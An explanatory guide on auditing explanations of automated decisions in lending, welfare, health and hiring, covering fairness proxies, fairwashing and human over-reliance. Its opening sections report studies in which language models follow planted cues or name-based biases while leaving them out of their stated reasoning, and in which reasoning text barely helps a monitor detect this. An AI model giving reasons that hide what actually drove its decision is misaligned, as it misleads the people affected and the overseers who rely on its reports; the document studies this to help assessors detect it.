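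Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a different definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the gap. The higher rates are therefore not good evidence that models became more honest after 2025. The definition alone can change the rate substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three ways of classifying the reasoning to the same 10,276 cases and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of the methods differed by more than 30 percentage points. An assessor can compare two systems only if their results come from the same classifier.

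Which part of the output the assessor reads matters even more. In a similar set of 10,506 influenced cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models acknowledged the cue only in their reasoning in 55.4% of cases, and in neither the reasoning nor the final answer in 11.8%. If the lender bases its letters to applicants on the final answer, the letters will omit most of the influences that the model acknowledged. A lender whose supplier withholds the full reasoning text can't find out how often this happens.

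Cues in these tests are usually part of the question, but a system that handles real applications may also fetch emails, notes and records through software tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They hid hints about the user's preferences either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned. Some hints were explicit statements of the preference, while others were raw emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer it.

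Gema and colleagues also used a stricter standard than mere mention. A model may note that the loan officer dislikes lending to freelancers and then argue for refusing a freelancer, without ever stating that the first led to the second. They counted only reasoning that stated a decision to follow the preference, and calculated

share of silent influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

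If a model follows the cue in half of its answers and discloses this in 60% of those, the cue influences 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers without being disclosed. In every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. Instructing the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap in seven of them and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about cues in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

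### Changing real applications instead of adding a cue

A planted cue is artificial, and a model that leaves a professor's opinion out of its explanation of an exam answer might still mention what matters in a loan decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model proposed features that might matter and, for each feature, wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that feature. If a feature had no effect, chance should turn approvals into refusals about as often as refusals into approvals. The researchers therefore compared the number of changes in each direction to find features that shifted decisions, and looked for those that the models gave as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

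Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical ones, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable for one applicant and outweighed by good credit for the other. Two Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and mostly didn't cite the writing style either.

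To test how much the method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour or penalise certain features. The method found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and wrongly flagged none of the 40 cases where the model stated its preference openly. It can only find features that a person or model proposes to test, and the two versions of an application may differ in ways other than the one intended.

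Paired applications can also reveal made-up reasons. If the stated reason for a refusal is high debt, the assessor can lower the debt and run the application again. If the result is still a refusal after the assessor has removed every stated problem, the stated reasons do not fully explain the decision. This is a deletion test for written reasons, and it complements the planted cue, which only detects omitted reasons.

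Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning text can help people notice misbehaviour even if it does not fully reflect the model's computation. Gema and colleagues found modest support for this. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and tried to detect tailored answers, scoring between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Adding the reasoning to the answer raised its score by at most 0.02, and made no detectable difference when the cue came through a tool. This may justify keeping the reasoning to help reviewers, but not presenting it in a refusal letter as the true reason for the decision.

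### What access to a model's internals adds

All of these language-model tests compare a model's inputs with its text output. Someone with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes in between. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, did this for mortgage decisions by Gemma-3-12B. They created 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names, so the approval rates gave no sign that race mattered.

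The average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann added a multiple of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White-associated names. At certain middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activations for refused applicants with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had little effect. Differences between names from the same racial group were much smaller and changed far fewer decisions, so the effect did not come merely from replacing one name with another.

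Tests of outputs alone would not have revealed this. But the experiment doesn't show that race influenced any ordinary decision, or that an explanation omitting race would have been false. The unmodified model treated the groups alike, and the strongest push was 40 times the average difference between them. The finding is better read as a warning that the model's behaviour could change. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for instructions that would produce a racial gap. One produced approval rates of 37.6% for White-associated names and 10.0% for Black-associated names. None of the most effective instructions mentioned race, though some told the model to consider the applicant's name.

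Researchers also can't yet turn such a signal into a reason a person could read. Tripathy and Buckmann tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into parts that people can often label, and found no part that corresponded to race. The signal may be spread over many parts, or the tool may have been too coarse. The effect also differed between models. In Qwen2.5-14B it was mainly on approvals of applicants with Black-associated names, and in Llama-3.1-8B the method produced no reliable changes. For now, internal access can help an assessor decide where to test harder, but the assessor still has to test the model's decisions.

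### The evidence to demand

The assessor should choose cases at random from the lender's real refusals, because a lender that picks its own examples will pick good ones. If 300 random letters pass a test without a single failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all letters would fail it. What to ask for depends on the system:

| System | Evidence | What counts as failure |
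|---|---|---|
| Points system, short tree or other readable model | The rules in the version now in use, with recalculated scores for the sampled letters | A stated reason that does not match the calculation |
| Opaque scoring model with feature attributions | Deletion tests on single inputs and pairs, with the method and comparison group fixed in advance; stability and randomisation checks | Another input moves the score clearly more than the top-ranked one, or explanations stay the same after randomisation |
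| Opaque scoring model with counterfactuals | A rerun of each changed file and of files close to it | The changed file still leads to refusal, or approval disappears after a further small improvement |
| Language model that decides or advises | The full reasoning text; paired applications with cues in every place from which the system reads; reruns without the cited problems; results from at least two classifiers | Cues change decisions without appearing in the reasons, or the refusal stands after every cited problem is gone |

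The lender needs to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model, changes its instructions or connects it to a new source of documents. If a supplier won't allow enough runs for the tests, the lender can't show that its letters are true, and should use a readable model or give the system a job where nobody has to explain its output.

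## Checking for biased rules learned in training

Even if every refusal letter passes these tests, the true reason for a refusal may be a bad one. If a letter correctly gives the applicant's postcode as the reason, the lender still has to decide whether the network should use postcodes at all. A network can learn such a rule from old files even if nobody at the lender wanted it.

### How a biased rule gets into a model

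The lender trains a network on past cases. Each case has inputs, such as income and postcode, and a label, the answer the network should learn to predict. Bias can come from the labels, the inputs or the selection of cases.

The easiest labels to find are the decisions staff made at the time. A network trained on loan officers' decisions learns to imitate them, so if the officers were harsher on applicants from one district, the network will be too. It will still score well on an accuracy test that uses the same labels, because the test counts agreement with the officers as correct.

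Developers often can't measure what they care about and have to predict a substitute. Huang and Grote mention two substitutes that caused harm: a school's past results, used to predict an individual student's grades, and a defendant's recent criminal history, which counts against people from heavily policed communities. A lender in a hurry might label a loan as bad if the borrower missed a payment in the first three months. Seasonal workers who pay late in winter but repay everything by autumn would then count as defaulters.

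Inputs can bias a model when they stand in for a protected trait. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such an input a proxy and gives the example of postal codes, which may correlate with nationality or ethnicity. A network can therefore still use nationality indirectly after it is deleted from the files. Some proxies are less obvious. A welfare fraud model in Rotterdam scored people partly on the languages they spoke, according to investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that even a person's number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing.

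Some groups may hardly appear in the training data. Kusner and Loftus suggest that face detection software that struggles with Black faces probably learned mostly from pictures of white people. Similarly, if the lender has refused nearly everyone from the flagged postcodes, it has almost no records of people there repaying a loan, and it won't get many more while it keeps refusing them.

### When spending stood in for illness

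American health systems use commercial software to find patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. They had the model's inputs, its target and what later happened to the 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients it scored at a large hospital. Outside researchers rarely get to see all three for a commercial model.

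The software automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

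The software did not use race as an input. It predicted how much a patient would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. On average they do, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Because the software predicted costs well for both groups, it underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

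To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three models in the same way to predict different things:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
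| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of these targets, but choosing one of them nearly doubles the share of Black patients who qualify. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

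Explanations of individual scores would probably not have exposed the problem. A feature attribution might have shown a patient that their score was low because last year's bills were low, which would be true and sound sensible. People needed to know that the score predicts spending, which a hospital can say in one sentence without examining the model's internals. An assessor should therefore ask early what the model predicts, and then ask who might score low on that measure for the wrong reasons.

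The software also referred patients in the top 45% of scores to their doctors, who could consider them for the programme. The doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

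### When staff cannot see the rule

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications staff should check by hand. The model's self-learning algorithm estimated the risk of an error from dozens of indicators, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the fining decision by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). Between March 2016 and October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Non-Dutch applicants whose files also showed other indicators were more likely to face a manual check. The data protection authority ruled this discriminatory because it had no objective justification. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful ways of processing nationality data, and the minister accepted its findings.

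The model was part of a larger scandal. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The benefits office had added the nationality indicator because of what earlier inspections had found. Such findings can be weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 100 in each group make a mistake on the form. Staff check 100 Dutch and 400 non-Dutch files at random, and find mistakes in 10 of the Dutch files and 40 of the non-Dutch files. A model that treats every unchecked file as correct will wrongly learn that non-Dutch parents are four times as likely to make mistakes.

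Staff would struggle to notice this because the system is opaque. If they receive a file without the indicators behind its score, they know only that the system has rated it risky. In 40 of the non-Dutch files they find a real mistake, which they can truthfully give as the reason for stopping the payments, but none of the 40 letters would explain why the office opened that file. Among parents who made mistakes, 90 of the 100 Dutch parents would keep their money, compared with 60 of the 100 non-Dutch parents. A list of indicators next to each score would at least have shown staff that "not Dutch" was one of them.

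The data protection authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the scandal, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). It later questioned whether many of the tax authority's algorithms complied with the GDPR. The tax authority considers it an exaggeration to call them unlawful, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025).

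### True explanations that hide a rule

Mattioli and colleagues accept that explanations can in principle uncover direct discrimination. If the lender's letters told applicants that they would have got the loan at an unflagged address, anyone who compared a few dozen letters would discover the postcode rule. They would not discover it if every letter instead said, equally truthfully, that an income of €5,000 would have been enough. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group and hides this by telling rejected applicants that they would have got the loan with twice the income.

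Tests of faithfulness won't catch a postcode rule that the lender's refusal letters leave out, because nothing in the letters is false. The assessor has to look for the omission, for example by changing only the postcode in a random sample of refused files and counting how many become approvals. If many do and the letters never mention postcodes, the lender's way of choosing explanations is hiding the rule, whether or not anyone intended that.

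A lender can also be selective when it explains the model as a whole. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) trained opaque models on data with known biases, then searched for short lists of rules that mostly gave the same outputs but looked fairer. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. On American census data about incomes, the opaque model had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. One rule list matched the model's output in 91% of cases but had a gap of 6 points. On data about reoffending in Florida, the racial gap was 17 points for the model and 8 for the rule list, but their outputs matched in only 75% of cases, which should make an assessor suspicious.

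Individual decisions were easier to disguise. For every rejected woman the researchers tested in the census data, they found a rule list that also rejected her but treated men and women with similar files equally.

It takes surprisingly little disagreement to hide a large gap. Suppose the lender's network approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. A rule list copies it exactly, except that it also approves 100 of the women whom the network refused. It now approves 60% of each group, so the 20-point gap has vanished, yet it still agrees with the network on 900 of the 1,000 applicants. For the smaller of two groups, or for either group if they are the same size,

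largest gap that can be hidden = share of cases with disagreement / group's share of all applicants

If a group makes up a tenth of all applicants, an explanation that disagrees with the network in 2% of all cases can hide a gap of 20 percentage points. The assessor should therefore ask how often the explanation agrees with the network in each group, not just on average.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations also work for people other than those the lender prepared them for, and can carry over to other models. They expect detection to be difficult in practice, so they propose instead calculating how much unfairness varies among all the simple models that agree closely with the opaque one. A wide range means that the lender could have picked a flattering explanation, but doesn't show that it did.

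### Hiring bias that the stated reasons omit

A language model can be biased without its written reasons showing it, even though nobody selected those reasons. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether to interview job candidates. They used real CVs and changed only the names, to suggest a different race or gender. They warned the models against bias in every prompt.

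With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. An auditor who looked only for discrimination against Black or female candidates would have missed these gaps.

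The models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they also examined 63 CVs where changing the name had changed the decision, and again found no mention. In loan tests in 2026, Arcuschin and colleagues found similar omissions, including in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning.

Removing names from CVs doesn't prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black institution such as Howard University or at a mostly White one of similar standing such as Georgetown. The models they tested favoured the candidates from the historically Black institutions. A college can signal more than race, but race seems to explain much of this gap, which shrank considerably when the researchers neutralised the part of the models' activations that corresponded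 to race in a separate dataset. The same intervention reduced bias to less than 2.5 points in every test. It requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap that the company description had caused, but the top-10% instruction brought it back. An assessor therefore has to test the exact prompt and documents the employer uses. A good result from a simplified test, or from an earlier version of the prompt, is weak evidence about the system in use.

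### Whether comparing outcomes is enough

Krishnan argued that people can find and correct discrimination by comparing results between groups, without understanding the model. The evidence mostly supports the claim about finding discrimination. Karvonen and Marks found the hiring bias by comparing decisions, while the models' explanations did not help. Obermeyer and colleagues found the health software's bias by comparing the health of patients with equal scores, and they greatly reduced it without making the model easier to understand.

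But they did need to know what the software predicted. When they compared costs instead of illnesses, the software looked fair. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who accepted cost as the right measure would have passed the software.

Averages can also hide rules whose effects cancel out. Suppose the lender refuses 30 out of 100 applicants in each of two groups. In one group, 10 of the refusals are due to the postcode rule. In the other, 10 are due to a rule against people who recently changed jobs. The refusal rate is 30% in both groups, so the audit finds no problem, even though 20 people were refused loans because of rules they might have successfully challenged.

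If the audit finds a gap, it doesn't show whether the bias affected any particular applicant. Suppose the lender refuses 40% of one group and 30% of another, and the groups are otherwise alike. About 10 of every 40 refusals in the first group are then due to the bias, but the refusal rates don't show which 10. To find out, someone has to rerun an applicant's file with a different postcode, which produces a counterfactual explanation.

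Outcome audits also come late because, as the researcher Hilde Weerts points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Someone who read the lender's three rules could have objected to the postcode rule before the lender refused anyone. So Krishnan is right that an assessor should compare outcomes whether or not the model is explainable, but these comparisons should not replace explanations.

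### A readable model that was still unfair

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so wrongly flagging an applicant is serious. The city chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

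The first version was still biased. In tests on applications from 2021 and 2022, it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The model had learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. But the bias is hard to explain as a copy of the caseworkers' prejudices, because when the city checked its existing process, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

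Whether the model looked unfair also depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share that it flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, Dutch applicants did worse. An imperfect model generally can't equalise all four measures if the groups differ in how many applications need investigating. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then reweighted the past cases used in training, which made the shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In *Researchworthiness*, a public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city described Smart Check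 as explainable and said it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In mid-2023, the city ran the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the right cases. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked for. The city stopped the trial in November 2023.

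Because the model was readable, journalists could inspect several versions and see how an invented applicant would score. But its curves show only how each input affects the score, not how common each input is in different groups or whether investigators will find anything wrong. Lighthouse Reports suspected that the threshold for flagging was too low, which would explain the extra investigations, but had no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

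Real systems can thus combine explainability and fairness in any way, although the two fairer examples are fair only on a particular measure:

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Fairer | Smart Check after reweighting: a readable model with almost equal shares of wrongful flags for Western and non-Western applicants, in tests only | The health software with its new target: 84% less of the measured bias, but no easier to read |
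| Unfair | Smart Check in the live trial: the same readable model, which wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often | The Dutch childcare benefits model: a self-learning system with dozens of indicators, which counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk |

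## Measuring whether reviewers can overrule wrong decisions

The lender's staff may be free to approve a loan that the system says to refuse, and EU law will require high-risk systems to allow this. That freedom is of little use if staff can't tell which refusals are wrong. Doctors could also overrule the software by adding patients to the American health programme, but they corrected little of its bias.

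Reviewers can fail by following the system when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by overruling it when it is right (under-reliance). A warning not to trust the computer may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so an assessor has to measure both.

### A test with 200 files

Suppose the assessor collects 200 applications for which the right decision is known. The network's recommendation is right in 160 of them and wrong in 40. Some reviewers see only the recommendations, while others also see explanations. Every decision is a yes or a no, so overruling a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. The table shows four possible results:

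| Reviewers | Wrong outputs overruled (of 40) | Correct outputs overruled (of 160) | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 10 | 16 | 154 (77%) |
| With explanations that help | 18 | 16 | 162 (81%) |
| With explanations that only make them more sceptical | 18 | 32 | 146 (73%) |
| With explanations that make them accept everything | 0 | 0 | 160 (80%) |

Without explanations, the reviewers are less accurate than the network alone. With helpful explanations, their accuracy rises to just above the network's 80%. The sceptical reviewers catch the same 18 errors but wrongly overrule twice as many correct outputs, so their accuracy is 73%.

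In the last row, accuracy rises from 77% to 80% even though the reviewers no longer catch any errors. A lender that reported only final accuracy could present this as proof that its explanations work.

In general,

final accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

where a is the system's accuracy, u is the share of correct outputs that reviewers overrule, and c is the share of wrong outputs that they overrule. Reviewers improve on the system only if c/u is greater than a/(1 − a). For a system that is right 80% of the time, they must be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a correct one. The reviewers without explanations manage 25% against 10%, a ratio of 2.5, and those with helpful explanations manage 4.5. If the system is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19. The better the system, the harder it is for human review to raise average accuracy, even if reviewers still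 rescue some applicants from mistakes.

Forty errors are too few for a firm conclusion. If two separate groups judged the files, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 10 against 18 about 6% of the time. The assessor needs about 90 errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size, which means about 450 files at this error rate. If each reviewer judges many files, the assessor needs more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Adding extra errors reduces the number of files needed, provided the assessor still uses the system's real accuracy in the formula, but reviewers who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious than they are at work.

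The lender also doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. A practical solution is to plant mistakes in realistic files, such as a mistyped postcode, an income of €3,000 that software read as €300, or a repaid loan still listed as outstanding. The test measures whether reviewers catch these kinds of mistakes, not whether they can predict defaults better than the network.

### Agreement is not reliance

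A reviewer who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer independently. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them reconsider. They ignore cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two shares from the rest:

- **Relative AI reliance.** Of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched.
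- **Relative self-reliance.** Of the cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person did not switch.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds a simpler measure, the share of all disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer. This measure shows how often people defer to the AI, but not whether they were right to do so.

Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each judged 16 reviews with AI advice, and half also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, highlighted by LIME. People who saw these explanations switched to correct advice in 38.9% of cases, compared with 29.6% for those who didn't, a difference of borderline statistical significance. There was no clear difference in how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice, which was 69.5% of cases with explanations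 and 71.9% without.

Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group also kept its own answer in 70.4% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the advice was right, so people mostly stuck with their answers whether or not the advice was right. With explanations, the two figures were 69.5% and 61.1%, so people had begun to distinguish good advice from bad.

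Buijsman uses this experiment to show that people can fail to benefit from an accurate AI. The AI was correct on 86% of reviews, yet its advice, when given without explanations, lowered people's accuracy from 55.5% to 53.9%. However, the researchers had selected the reviews so that the AI was correct on only half of those they showed, so anyone who accepted all its advice would have scored 50%. The experiment therefore provides some evidence of how people treat right and wrong advice, but little evidence of how much accuracy they lose in normal use.

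Participants' trust in the AI was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a lender that relied on a trust questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from following advice too often or too rarely overall and one from misjudging which advice to follow. It reanalyses another experiment with hotel reviews, in which some people saw coloured words and others were told how accurate the AI was. Both groups lost about the same amount by following the AI too often or too rarely, but those who knew its accuracy were better at judging which advice to follow. Stating the system's accuracy takes the lender almost no effort, so explanations should have to work better than that. But stating accuracy can have little effect. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues,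 described by Buijsman, people who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people who were told 60% still agreed 75% of the time.

### Whether better systems make reviewers careless

Checking a recommendation takes effort, and that effort is less often worthwhile when the system is usually right. Dell'Acqua (2022) models this choice mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and shows that a more accurate system can, in theory, lead to worse final decisions, because people stop checking before the system is good enough to do without them.

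Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, purely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey, so each applicant's real test score was available. Recruiters received recommendations from a nearly perfect system, one that was right in about 85% of cases, one that was right in about 75%, or none at all. They knew how accurate their system was and practised on 12 applications before the 32 that counted. After excluding people who failed an attention check and adjusting for the recruiters' characteristics, Dell'Acqua found:

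| System's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The study provides only thin evidence for the claim it is famous for, that better AI made recruiters worse. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the gap approaches significance only on a ten-point scale that also takes the recruiters' confidence into account. In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with good AI did slightly better than recruiters with no AI. A popular version of the story, which Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes from a book by Ethan Mollick, has them doing worse.

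The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than everyone else. But carelessness can't be the main reason for the poor result with the 85% accurate system, because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 85% of the time, not 74%. These recruiters must have overruled more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Even those with the nearly perfect system rejected about 15% of its advice.

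None of the participants saw reasons for the recommendations, so the experiment shows what happens when a lender gives staff an accurate but opaque system and the power to overrule it, which is a common arrangement. It can't show whether explanations would have helped.

### Following biased advice

Overruling matters most when the system's errors follow a pattern that harms a particular group. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians could overrule such errors, using 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They gave the clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some predictions from a normal model and some from a deliberately biased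 one. About half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The advice changed this as follows:

| Advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased advice caused an 11-point drop, and the explanations recovered about 2 of those points, which may be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is possible, but these explanations are unlikely to recover all 11 points.

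According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed clinicians that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know AI models could be systematically biased, so many may not have known what to look for.

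In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems whose racial preferences varied in strength. Participants saw five candidates at a time: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's aim (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). People showed little bias without AI advice but adopted the system's preferences when its advice was biased. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Wilson and colleagues found that even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed the bias in some circumstances.

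The test with 200 files would miss this kind of failure. If four of the five candidates are qualified, choosing any of those four is defensible, and the bias appears only in the pattern of choices. To find it, the assessor can again compare reviewers who see the system's output with reviewers who don't. If only those who see it approve fewer applicants from one district than similar applicants from elsewhere, the lender's human review is passing on the network's bias, regardless of the accuracy figures.

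### Explanations that make checking easier

Most of these explanations took effort to use and left people unsure whether the advice was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that this was why the explanations had so little effect. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have no reason to check it.

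They tested this in five studies with 731 people who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line showing the path, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve by hand, it reduced over-reliance.
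- Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more over-reliance than the line did, and were no better than giving no explanation.
- If the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

The lender can apply the same idea. A chart of thirty feature attributions is like the written directions, because a reviewer would have to work through the whole file to use it. A reviewer can check the sentence "monthly income read as €300" in five seconds when it appears next to an image of the payslip.

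A line through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, but few real explanations prove anything. The coloured words in a hotel review don't prove an answer right or wrong, and neither does a list of reasons why an applicant may default. For such tasks, *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) proposes also showing reviewers the explanation of a second model that disagrees with the first. A lender's reviewer might then see the best case for approving the loan as well as the reasons for refusing it.

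Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice, for instance by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that this reduced over-reliance in an earlier experiment, but people also followed correct advice less often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so the lender shouldn't choose a design based on what staff prefer.

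### What newer experiments add

Language models can explain their advice in fluent sentences, which are easier to read than charts, but so far there is little sign that these explanations make errors easier to catch. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overruled wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. The gain resembles the last row of the lender's table, where accuracy improves because reviewers defer more to a system that is usually right.

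The same experiment compared a single combined recommendation with separate advice for each type of input. People overruled wrong advice less often when they received separate advice, although it might seem easier to question.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations when making decisions tended to report relying more on the AI, though this link was weak. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI. These are only correlations, and people who already doubt an AI may be more inclined to look at the evidence. Still, a lender that shows staff a well-written summary should make the original documents just as easy to open.

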